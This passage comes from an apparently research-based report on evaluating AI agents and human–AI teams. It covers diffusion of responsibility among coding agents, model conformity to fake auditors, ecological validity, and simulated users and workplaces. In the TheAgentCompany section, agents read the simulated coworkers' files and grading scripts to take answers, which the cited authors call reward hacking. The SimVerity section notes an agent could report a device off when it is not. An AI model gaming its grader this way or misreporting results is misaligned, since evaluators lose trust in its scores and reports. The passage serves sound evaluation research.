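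Some of the interventions added safety instructions, so for a fairer comparison the researchers also tested a single agent with two sentences added to its instructions making it responsible for the system's safety. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. But making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26.4 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 31.8 points.

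Making one coder responsible helped, but making all eight responsible did not. If the only problem had been that nobody mentioned the whole system, telling all eight should have worked too. The result fits diffusion of responsibility, since each of the eight could still leave the job to the others. The cause could also be practical, because the coders work at the same time. One that finishes early may have no complete program to test, whereas a designated lead may treat testing as a job to return to later.

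### Auditors that never ran

In the other main study of AI agents, *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) ran 22,500 trials with three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). In each trial, a model had to find the right identification code by linking three facts scattered through computer logs. The prompt always contained a wrong code, presented as an unverified guess. It also named up to five fictitious AI auditors that would supposedly check the model's answer and correct any mistakes.

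If there were two or more auditors, the prompt added that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong code. Background text came from three existing benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's accuracy varied with it:

| Auditors in the prompt | Do they endorse the wrong code? | GAIA text | SWE-bench text | Multi-Challenge text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No auditors | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | No | 96% | 97% | 25% |
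| 2 | Yes | 43% | 23% | 9% |
| 5 | Yes | 53% | 37% | 8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also fell with two auditors, to between 59% and 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy stayed within two points of its level without auditors.

With one auditor, accuracy changed by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The large drops mostly came with the second auditor, when the prompt also introduced the false consensus. Shehata and Li conclude that the mechanism is the expected consensus, not the presence of others. Most of their results are therefore evidence of conformity rather than diffusion of responsibility, since a model that accepts a wrong answer because its peers endorse it isn't leaving the work to them. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) treats the influence of a mistaken group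 on one agent as peer pressure.

GPT-5.4's fall from 98% to 25% with a single auditor is the exception. It adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those trials, so in most of its failures it gave neither answer clearly enough to count. This looks more like leaving the job to the auditor, but it happened with only one model and one kind of background text. The study also had no trials with two or five auditors who hadn't agreed on anything, which would have shown whether the number of auditors alone matters.

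### Cause or resemblance

Calling these results diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain them. In the seizure experiment, every listener heard the same cries for help and only the supposed number of other listeners changed, so we can say that believing others were listening caused people to hold back. In *Aligning AI Teams*, the job changed along with the number of agents. The lone agent had to build a whole program, while each coder on a team had to build an eighth of one. As Srinivasan and colleagues note, keeping to one's assigned part can be sensible, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work may cause harm of its own. Their results show that teams left safety problems unattended, but they don't yet show that the presence of other agents was the reason.

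An evaluator could test for diffusion of responsibility without deciding whether an AI agent feels responsible for anything. She could ask an agent to approve or reject a finished program, telling it in some runs that it is the only reviewer and in others that one or four more agents will review the same program, without mentioning their opinions. Suppose the agent runs a full test 90% of the time when it believes it is alone and 50% of the time when it believes there are four others. Since nothing else changed, the belief that others could check must have made the agent less ready to check, and "diffusion" would be the name for that cause.

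She couldn't use the bystander formula to work out what five such agents would achieve together. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would run the test would be 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). But copies of one model tend to do the same thing, and if all five always acted alike, the chance would be 50%. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express this kind of redundancy as an effective team size. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ between their answers,

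effective team size = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Five agents with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that when copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, debated hard multiple-choice questions, their effective team size levelled off at about 1.2, even with 30 copies.

The copies' answers had a correlation of about 0.97 before they had seen one another's work. They were redundant because they were alike, and would have been just as redundant if each copy had tried as hard as it could. An evaluator who measured only the team's disappointing result could easily mistake this redundancy for diffusion of responsibility. The result resembles social loafing, as in the Ringelmann effect, an old finding that people contribute less individually as their group grows. To tell the two apart, the evaluator would have to record what each agent does alone,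 what it does when it believes there are others, and what the whole team does together.

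## Ecological validity and what laboratories leave out

Suppose a researcher pays 300 people online to answer trivia questions with an AI's help, and finds that they accept 60% of its wrong answers. A hospital manager says the study "lacks ecological validity" and so doesn't apply to her nurses. The study differs from her wards in many ways, including the pay, the subject and how often the AI is wrong. She may be right that it doesn't apply, but she hasn't said which of these differences would change the result.

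### From cues to settings

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the 1940s for something different, the correlation between a cue that a person can perceive and a state of the world that she has to infer. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates this with someone guessing a stranger's age. Grey hair has high ecological validity if it correlates strongly with age. Brunswik used the term "cue utilization" for the correlation between grey hair and the person's guesses. It can differ from ecological validity because a person may depend heavily on a poor cue or ignore a good one.

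This older meaning still matters to anyone who plants errors in an AI's output. Suppose an AI tool gives sources for half of its answers. Of 100 answers, 45 of the 50 with sources are right, but only 30 of the 50 without sources are. The correlation between having sources and being right is about 0.35. A worker who checks only the unsourced answers will catch 20 of the 25 errors by checking half the answers. If a researcher spreads planted errors evenly among sourced and unsourced answers, the correlation disappears and she catches only half of them. She accepts 20% of wrong answers at work and 50% in the experiment, even though she checks answers the same way in both.

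Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which means sampling situations as well as people. According to *Keep it real*, Brunswik thought psychologists had a "double standard" because they sampled people to generalise to a population but picked stimuli and tasks by hand. An evaluator following Brunswik would draw a random sample of the answers the tool had given at work, with whatever errors and cues they contained.

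Researchers later treated the two ideas as one. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) documents that most now use "ecological validity" for how far an experiment resembles real life or generalises to it, and seldom explain how they judged this. The dispute about artificial experiments is older than the term. At the end of the 19th century, Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pushing a latch. A critic called Mills objected that cats in small enclosures couldn't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming a concrete fault in them.

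Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike. They argue that nobody has a good measure of how natural or complex an experiment is, and that "the real world" is too vague a target for any finding to generalise to. They advise naming the context. In their own field, the study of how people look at one another, they would replace "real-world attention" with narrower topics such as cake-baking attention and waiting-room attention. For AI, a target might be "engineers who have used a coding agent for six months and approve about 40 requests a day". Naming the target doesn't show that a finding holds there, but it lets others work out what would count against it.

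Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity*, argue for dropping the term. They looked at 118 engineering papers with "ecological validity" in the title or abstract. In 37% of them the term appeared nowhere else, and another 31% mentioned it without defining it. They prefer "external validity" for results and "mundane realism" for methods. The older term seems harmless when writers specify which setting they mean, but judging by these figures, few do.

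### Validity and realism

*The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* (Wilson, Westgate and Aronson, 2025) describes external validity as how safely one can assume that a causal relationship holds at other times, in other places and among other people. Ecological validity, in its current sense, is narrower and concerns whether a result carries over from the study's setting to the setting of interest. For example, a result could hold in laboratories in Paris, Lagos and Seoul but not in any office.

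Realism is a property of the experiment itself, and it takes more than one form. Mundane realism, or surface realism, is how closely the events in a study resemble those of everyday life. Psychological realism is how closely participants' mental processes resemble those that occur in everyday life. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Cyberball, an online game of catch in which the other two players, both controlled by a computer program, stop throwing the ball to the participant. The game has low mundane realism because hardly anyone meets this situation in ordinary life. But most participants find being left out very unpleasant, and the feeling is presumably much like that of exclusion elsewhere.

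A study can also look realistic without recreating the psychology of the real setting. A researcher might furnish a room as a hospital ward, with real drug charts and a working scanner, but everyone in it would know that the patient was a mannequin. Pinson and colleagues point out that people often assume making an experiment more realistic makes its results more valid. To show that it has, researchers must compare the results with what happens outside the laboratory, which is hard because people may behave differently when observed.

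### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

Some researchers deny that experiments need to resemble settings outside the laboratory. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) argues that critics often fault experiments for failing to generalise when nobody meant them to. An experimenter may only want to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does, or to test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory.

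One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which had a choice of two artificial mothers. One was made of bare wire and gave milk, and the other was covered in cloth and gave none. According to a common theory of the time, infants become attached to whoever feeds them, but the monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother. The experiment tested the theory even though no wild monkey faces this choice, because the theory implied that the monkeys would prefer the mother that gave milk.

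Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, argues that resemblance can even hinder an investigation. Suppose a freeway is wet, and we want to know whether it rained or somebody washed the road. Wet streets in the next town closely resemble the wet freeway, but somebody could have washed them too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree resemble it much less, but they are much better evidence of rain.

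The same reasoning applies to overreliance. Suppose office staff let wrong AI answers through. One researcher thinks they defer to the AI, and another thinks checking takes them too long. Both would expect errors to get through in a faithful copy of the office, so the copy couldn't show which explanation is right. A more artificial experiment could show the correct source passage beside every answer, so that checking took two seconds. If people still accepted the errors, lack of time couldn't be the whole explanation.

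Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, make a similar distinction. They say that ecological validity may help researchers estimate how common something is in a population, but that researchers don't need it to test a causal hypothesis, which is the purpose of experiments. Safety evaluators often want the estimate, however. An evaluator who writes that staff will miss 30% of an AI's mistakes intends the figure to apply outside the laboratory, so she can't use Mook's defence.

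### Three kinds of claim

How much a study must resemble the setting of interest therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Example | What has to match the setting of interest |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | Experienced nurses can drop a correct dose after wrong AI advice | The kind of people and the behaviour named in the claim |
| This happens more under A than B | They do so more often when the AI sounds certain | Also, anything that could cancel or reverse the difference |
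| This happens at rate *r* | They do so for 12% of wrong doses | Also, anything that affects the rate, in its usual proportions |

A single clear case can show that a behavior is possible, even in an unrealistic laboratory setting. But finding no cases proves little. If none of 30 nurses abandons a correct dose, the true rate among similar nurses could still be almost 10%, even before allowing for differences between the laboratory and the ward.

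Researchers who test driving simulators have names for the gap between the second claim and the third. A simulator has absolute validity for speed if people drive as fast in it as they do on the road. It has relative validity if a change to the road affects their speed in the same direction and by a similar amount in both settings. *Driving simulator validation for speed research* (Godley, Triggs and Fildes, 2002) compared 24 people in an instrumented car with 20 in a simulator as they approached junctions and bends, some of which had rumble strips. Both groups slowed similarly for the strips, but people generally drove faster in the real car. A road engineer could use this simulator to decide whether to lay the strips, but not to predict cars' speeds at the junction.

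Relative validity depends on how one expresses the difference. Suppose a warning label cuts the share of wrong AI answers that people accept from 60% to 45% in an experiment, and from 20% to 15% in an office. The label prevents a quarter of the accepted errors in both places, so the relative effect carries over. But an evaluator who used the experiment's absolute effect to predict the office's would expect 15 fewer accepted errors per 100 wrong answers, when the actual reduction is five.

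In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Mitchell (2012) used 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results, taken from 82 meta-analyses, to check how often laboratory effects carry over to the field. Overall the two agreed well, but in 30 comparisons (14%) the effect reversed direction in the field, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since an effect close to zero can easily come out positive in one set of studies and negative in another.

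Results from industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, carried over best from the laboratory to the field, while social psychology had the most effects that reversed direction. This is mildly encouraging for experiments on AI at work, but less so for diffusion of responsibility, which comes from social psychology. Social loafing, a closely related effect in which people work less hard in groups, did keep its direction. In a 1993 meta-analysis by Karau and Williams, the average effect was 0.47 standard deviations in laboratory samples and 0.25 in field samples. An evaluator who used the laboratory figure to estimate the effect in a workplace would have overestimated it by almost a factor of two.

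### Radiologists in two places

Radiology offers a rarer comparison, in which the same experts judge the same cases in both settings. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with a set that none of the nine had read before. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than usual. The researchers compared each decision to recall a woman for further tests with the one made in the clinic.

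On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their clinic results were also more alike (p < 0.01). An evaluator with only the laboratory results would have underestimated how accurate and consistent the radiologists were at work. A common worry about experiments is the opposite, that people will be on their best behaviour.

Five years later, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) got a different result. In *Screening Mammography*, they gave ten expert readers in Australia sets of 200 examinations that the readers had reported over the previous five years. By the study's measure, the readers' overall accuracy was, if anything, higher in the test than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues think the earlier result may have come from unequal information, because Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

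Their study supports the idea that information matters more than the room. Five of the readers did the test twice, once at their usual workstation and once in a laboratory, and agreed with their original reports almost equally well in both places (Kendall's W was 0.72 at the workstation and 0.73 in the laboratory). The other five read in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms, and their agreement was 0.69. The comparison between the two groups is only suggestive because they were different people.

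These figures make the agreement look stronger than it was. For two readings, W converts to a rank correlation of 2W − 1, so 0.5 means no relationship and 0.73 means a correlation of 0.46. To find out how much agreement was possible, Soh and colleagues had five more experts read one set twice under identical conditions. Their W was 0.77, a correlation of only 0.54. Most of the disagreement between clinic and test is therefore the ordinary inconsistency of people making hard judgments. An evaluator who compares two settings needs a similar baseline to avoid attributing this inconsistency to the laboratory.

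Soh and colleagues suggest that tests may inflate sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. The increase could have come from how they chose the cases. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Missed cancers were so scarce that five sets had fewer than ten, so the readers' usual sensitivity was almost certainly higher. A reader with a 70% chance of catching any of these cancers on any day would be expected to catch 14 of the 20 on rereading, even if nothing about her or the setting had changed. Real cancers vary in difficulty, which would make the increase smaller, but the selection would still raise the score.

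### When errors are rare

Cancers are also rarer in screening than in most experiments. In Soh and colleagues' sets, about one examination in ten contained a cancer, compared with about seven in a thousand in ordinary screening.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed how much the frequency of targets can affect a search. They asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who seldom found anything gave up looking sooner.

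The effect also occurs in clinical work, not just among volunteers looking at artificial pictures. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 known cancers to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%. The laboratory session made radiologists look better than they were at work, whereas the laboratory in Gur and colleagues' study made them look worse. Both studies may be right, because extra information in the clinic can help radiologists more than the rarity of cancers hurts them.

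Missing more when errors are rare is partly sensible. Let p be the share of AI answers that are wrong. To keep her total losses as low as possible, a person should flag an answer when what she sees is at least

[(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. Suppose a missed error costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. If half of the answers are wrong, the threshold is 1/20, so she should flag anything that isn't plainly right. If 1% are wrong, it is 99/20, or about 5, and she should let mildly suspicious answers pass. The same careful person will catch fewer errors at the lower rate, just as checking every answer may stop being worth her time.

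Low error rates are hard to reproduce in experiments. At an error rate of 1%, a participant has to see about 1,000 answers to encounter ten errors, and few people will sit through that. Most experiments therefore use a much higher error rate, and so probably overestimate the share of errors people would catch at work.

### What else changes

Typical experiments differ from workplaces in several ways, including how often errors occur. The table shows which way each difference probably biases a laboratory estimate. These directions are inferences, because hardly anyone has measured them for people working with AI.

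| In the laboratory | Overreliance | Workarounds | Diffusion of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors and obstacles are frequent | Too low | Too high | Too low |
| Mistakes cost participants little | Too high | Either | Too high |
| Participants have plenty of time | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| The session lasts an hour or two | Too low | Too low | Either |
| Colleagues are absent or are strangers | Either | Too low | Either |
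| Researchers watch, but no manager follows up | Either | Too low | Either |
| Participants are novices | Too high | Too low | Either |
| Participants guess the purpose | Either | Too low | Too low |

Stakes are the hardest to reproduce. Martin Orne observed in *Hypnosis, Motivation, and Ecological Validity* (1970) that everyone involved in an experiment treats it as an episode cut off from the rest of life, like playing a game or crying at a sad film. A participant who accepts a wrong answer can forget about it afterwards, so she has less reason to check. The lack of real stakes could make workarounds more or less common. A nurse in a mock ward has no patient in pain to make her skip a scan, but nobody will be harmed if she does.

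Laboratory participants with ten minutes for each case can check things that a radiologist with three minutes can't, and they don't take part for long enough to form habits. In the hospital system with the blood-clot tool, radiologists rejected the AI's flags much less often by the second year, a change that an afternoon's experiment would have missed. Many workarounds, such as carrying spare barcodes on a belt, also take time to develop.

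Nurses also learn such tricks from one another, so a participant working alone will probably use fewer. The effect of colleagues on diffusion of responsibility is less predictable. It may depend on whether people can see one another, as the bystanders on the surveillance footage could. At work, people may also know from experience which colleagues read documents before signing them. Strangers on a laboratory team don't know this, so they might expect too much or too little of one another.

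Differences in accountability may make participants more or less careful in a laboratory than at their desks. They know that a researcher is recording their clicks, which may make them more careful, but their mistakes won't come up at their next appraisal, which may make them less careful. For workarounds, the effect of being recorded is probably stronger, because few people like to be seen breaking a rule.

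Most of this research uses novices. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, and that in 45% of them the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI. People who know little about a task start with more wrong answers and have less knowledge with which to judge bad advice, so they will probably accept more of it than professionals would. The breast radiologists at Urbanside, by contrast, mostly dismissed the AI's marks. Novices are a fair choice for studying how beginners use AI, but a poor one if the result is supposed to apply to nurses.

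### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants also try to work out what a study is for. In the early 1960s, Orne called the cues that reveal its purpose "demand characteristics". These include rumours about the study, the instructions, and the procedure itself. To show how far people will go along with an experimenter, Orne gave them piles of sheets covered in additions and told them to tear up each sheet after finishing it and start the next. They continued for hours and, when asked about it afterwards, had often found a purpose for the task, such as testing their endurance.

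A laboratory study of overreliance could underestimate or overestimate it, because participants respond to what they think the study is about. Someone told to "review the AI's answers carefully" will guess that some are wrong and check them more closely than she would at work. Someone given a chatbot and told to use it may copy its answers because she thinks the researcher wants her to. The log would show her accepting wrong advice from the AI, even though she was deferring to the experimenter.

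A cover story, like the one in the Dutch barcode study, partly avoids this problem. Where that isn't possible, researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, though polite participants may not admit that they guessed. Orne also suggested describing the procedure to people who hadn't taken part and asking how they would expect to behave. If they predict the result, the real participants could have worked it out too. This doesn't prove that they did, since some results are easy to predict simply because they also hold in everyday life.

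The effects listed in the table can't be added up. Novices and a lack of stakes tend to make an experiment overestimate overreliance, while frequent errors and plenty of time tend to make it underestimate overreliance, and nobody knows which pair has the larger effect. It is better to vary the feature in doubt. Wilson and colleagues describe how Stanley Milgram did this in his studies of obedience, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. To test whether the prestige of Yale University was making people obey, Milgram repeated the experiment in a seedy office in an industrial town. Obedience was slightly lower but still very high, so prestige explained only a little of it. An AI researcher could similarly run one task with error rates of 30%, 10% and 2%. If people catch a steadily smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the share caught at the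 30% error rate shouldn't be applied to a tool that is wrong 1% of the time.

### Staged worlds

David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, has described a method that falls between watching people at work and running a conventional experiment. In what Woods calls a staged world, researchers first study the work to find out what makes it difficult. They then write a scenario that recreates those difficulties and ask experienced practitioners to deal with it, recording what each person looks at, says and does. The surroundings can be simplified, but the problem has to be one that practitioners recognise.

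Patterson, Roth and Woods used this approach to study how intelligence analysts cope with too much information. They asked ten professional analysts to explain the 1996 failure of the Ariane 501 rocket, using a database of about 2,000 documents. The task had features that make such work hard, including a short deadline and a subject outside the analysts' expertise. Some of the documents were already out of date or wrong, so the researchers could trace how inaccurate statements passed from the database into an analyst's account without having to plant errors.

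A staged world for permission requests might be based on the engineer with her 40 approvals. Researchers would give 12 experienced engineers a coding agent they already use and two hours of realistic work, with a colleague waiting for the result. The agent would make 60 requests, most of them harmless, but three would go beyond the task. The researchers would record whether each engineer opened the file named in a request, then review the recording with her and ask what she had noticed.

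Such a study can show that experienced engineers approve requests they shouldn't, and how they come to do it. If the researchers randomly assigned the wording of the requests and recruited considerably more engineers, it could also show whether one wording worked better than another. It would be a poor way to estimate how often engineers approve bad requests. If five of the 12 approved a particular bad request, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 68%. One bad request in 20 is also probably far more than an agent would make in ordinary use, and the engineers would know they were in a study.

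A staged world also depends on the fieldwork behind it. If researchers never noticed that engineers normally read the agent's plan before the first request appears, they may leave the plan out of the scenario. The engineers would then approve requests without information they usually have, and the recordings would not show that it was missing.

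## Simulated users, workplaces and tools in tests of AI agents

A staged world keeps the practitioner but simplifies her surroundings. Most tests of AI agents replace the people too. A language model plays the customer or colleague, and software stands in for the company's files, websites and machines. Evaluators also need the agent to behave as if the people and surroundings were real. Researchers have checked several of these substitutions by running the same tasks with the real and simulated versions, and the results often differed.

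### Customers played by a model

In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model, the user simulator, gets a script describing what the customer wants and chats with the agent. The agent looks up and changes orders under the company's policy. Afterwards, software checks whether the database is in the expected state.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024) and varied only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. An evaluator who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could therefore report an improvement of almost nine points even if the agent had not improved.

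They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks where it had succeeded in all five. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50% by design. With US participants it was 45.2%, which looks close. But Seshadri and colleagues also compared the rates level by level, using

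calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulator at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the conversations with people. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it managed only 39.0% with people. Such errors partly cancel out in an average.

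Some of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers sorted them. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks probably ended up in the hardest group because of bad luck. Luck doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, since the agent was about as likely to have had good luck as bad on tasks in the middle of the range.

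The simulator represented Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) less accurately than White speakers of Standard American English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. The agent also succeeded less often with the AAVE speakers (39.4% of the time compared with 50.6%). That gap was wider among people aged 55 and over (33.4% compared with 52.1%), though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE.

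For Indian participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English of the same age. This comparison is less secure because each group had only about 40 people, which gives roughly 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. Chance would often move the observed success rate by seven or eight points in samples this small, and because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, these movements add to the error rather than cancelling out.

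### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators, using a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models that developers had trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models were bad at following the script.

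Researchers describe the usual user simulator as an "easy mode" for the agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15.3% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. A simulated customer may open with her full name, email address and order number, while a person might give a first name and wait to be asked for the rest. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to suggest trying something else.

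Zhou and colleagues combined six kinds of resemblance between simulated users and people into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling the simulator to act more like a person brought some of its habits closer to people's but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

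Much of the index compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety. If 15% of customers were polite in every message and the rest in none, a simulator that was polite in 15% of its messages in every conversation would get a perfect score for politeness, yet the agent would never meet a customer who was never polite.

The people in these studies were paid to play customers from a script, which they could misread or half forget, whereas a real customer knows what she wants. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the failures blamed on people might not happen with real customers, so the true success rate could be higher than the rate with participants and closer to the rate with simulators.

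### What a cooperative user does to overreliance

Neither study measured overreliance, but an evaluator might well use such a simulator to measure how often users let an agent's mistakes through. An agreeable, well-organised simulator would give the agent better information, so the agent would make fewer mistakes, but it would also object less, so it would let a larger share of them through. The figures below are invented to show what could happen.

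| | With people | With a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Agent makes a mistake | 30 | 15 |
| User lets the mistake pass | 18 | 12 |
| Share of mistakes that pass | 60% | 80% |
| Mistakes that pass, per 100 conversations | 18 | 12 |

With the simulator, the wrong-advice rate is too high (80% instead of 60%), but the number of harmful mistakes is too low (12 instead of 18). An evaluator who reported only one of these figures could make people look more gullible or safer than they are.

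A simulator can also catch mistakes that a real customer would miss, because it can compare the agent's answer with a script that specifies exactly what the customer wants, whereas a person may only half remember what she asked for. Whichever effect is larger, the result measures how readily the simulator accepts mistakes. It could still help show which of two agents makes errors that are easier to spot, if someone had checked that people and the simulator spot the same ones.

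Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study may have relied too much on the agent. Of the conversations that the software marked as failures, they judged 70.6% successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the software's rule is too strict, which is plausible because the rule accepts only one final state of the database as correct. But a customer sees only the chat, and some participants may have believed an agent that said it had changed the order when it hadn't. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing participants the database and asking them to judge the conversations again.

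### Patients played by a model

Medical advice is a harder test of simulated users, because the user has to describe a problem she doesn't understand. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

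| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group named relevant conditions more often than people who had a model, and chose the right course of action about as often. An evaluator who tested only the models would have expected a large benefit.

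In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their score when tested alone. In a sample of 30 conversations, the person's first message left out important information in 16. Even when a model suggested a right condition, people often failed to use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. In people's final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were right, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

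The simulated patients did worse than the models alone at naming conditions, so they reproduced some of the difficulty. A simulator that made every scenario easier by the same amount could still show which ones give people trouble. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line relating simulated patients' scores to people's scores across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario on which simulated patients scored ten points higher was also ten points easier for people. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models, so the simulated scores did not help predict people's. For choosing what to do, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios, but all of their margins of error exclude 1.

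The simulated patients also varied too little. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each combination of scenario and model, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten patients chose the right course of action or none did. Real people given the same scenario disagreed much more.

The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) and the conversations date from 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms, so 34.5% isn't a reliable estimate of the success rate of people who consult a chatbot today. But even in 2024, the models named a relevant condition almost every time when tested without users, so their medical knowledge wasn't the main problem.

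### Coworkers made of files

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark that simulates a software company with 17 coworkers whom the agent can message. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, used it to compare ways of giving an agent access to its tools. During test development, some agents with a shell, which lets them run almost any command, read the files that defined the simulated coworkers instead of messaging them. Others found the benchmark's grading scripts online and took the answers from them.

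This shortcut existed only because the workplace was simulated, since no real colleague keeps everything she knows in a text file. It would distort any measure of how readily an agent consults people. An agent that should ask the finance director before moving money would appear never to ask, though in a real company it might have had no other way to get the information. The shortcut would also inflate the agent's success rate. Mak and colleagues call the behaviour reward hacking. Calling it a workaround would be harder to justify, unless someone had told the agents that the files were off limits.

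Mak and colleagues encrypted the simulated coworkers' files and blocked access to the online scripts before the runs they report, and they don't say how often either shortcut occurred. They also fixed the coworkers, which sometimes missed messages, ended conversations too early or kept memories from a previous task. Such faults could easily distort a test of diffusion of responsibility. An agent that asks a colleague to check something and never hears back may go ahead without the check, and a grader might conclude that the agent had left the job to someone else.

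With a shell, the two models Mak and colleagues tested scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher on TheAgentCompany than with a fixed list of 60 tools. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that such a score measures the model together with its tools, instructions and surroundings. To compare models, an evaluator has to hold the rest fixed. Safety scores also depend on the whole setup. An agent without a shell couldn't have read the coworkers' files, so the fact that it didn't would not be evidence of restraint.

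### A light that was still on

Simulated machines can also differ from real ones in small ways that matter to an agent. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same commands in a smart-home simulator and on real lights in a home, with a camera watching. The simulator passed all 240 trials. The number of real failures depended on what the researchers counted as success:

| What had to be right | Failures in 240 trials |
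|---|---|
| The light itself, as the camera saw it, a set fraction of a second after the command | 42 |
| The light's state according to the home's software, at the same moment | 20 |
| The light itself, once it had settled | 0 |

Zhan and colleagues call the chance that something fails in reality after passing in simulation the false clearance risk:

false clearance risk = P(fails in reality | passes in simulation).

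The failure rate was 42/240 (17.5%) at the camera's early check and zero once the light had settled. In the early failures, the light was still on shortly after the command to switch it off. This is harmless with a lamp, but an agent that switches off a heater, checks too soon and reports that it is off would give its owner false information. An evaluator who used only the simulator would miss this error.

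Adding a second simulator didn't help, because it agreed with the first on every trial where both gave a verdict. Their agreement showed only that both missed the same kind of failure. The 17.5% figure comes from one home. At two other sites, the reported and settled states were always right, but the cameras there couldn't time events shorter than a second, so nobody knows whether the early failures occurred there too.

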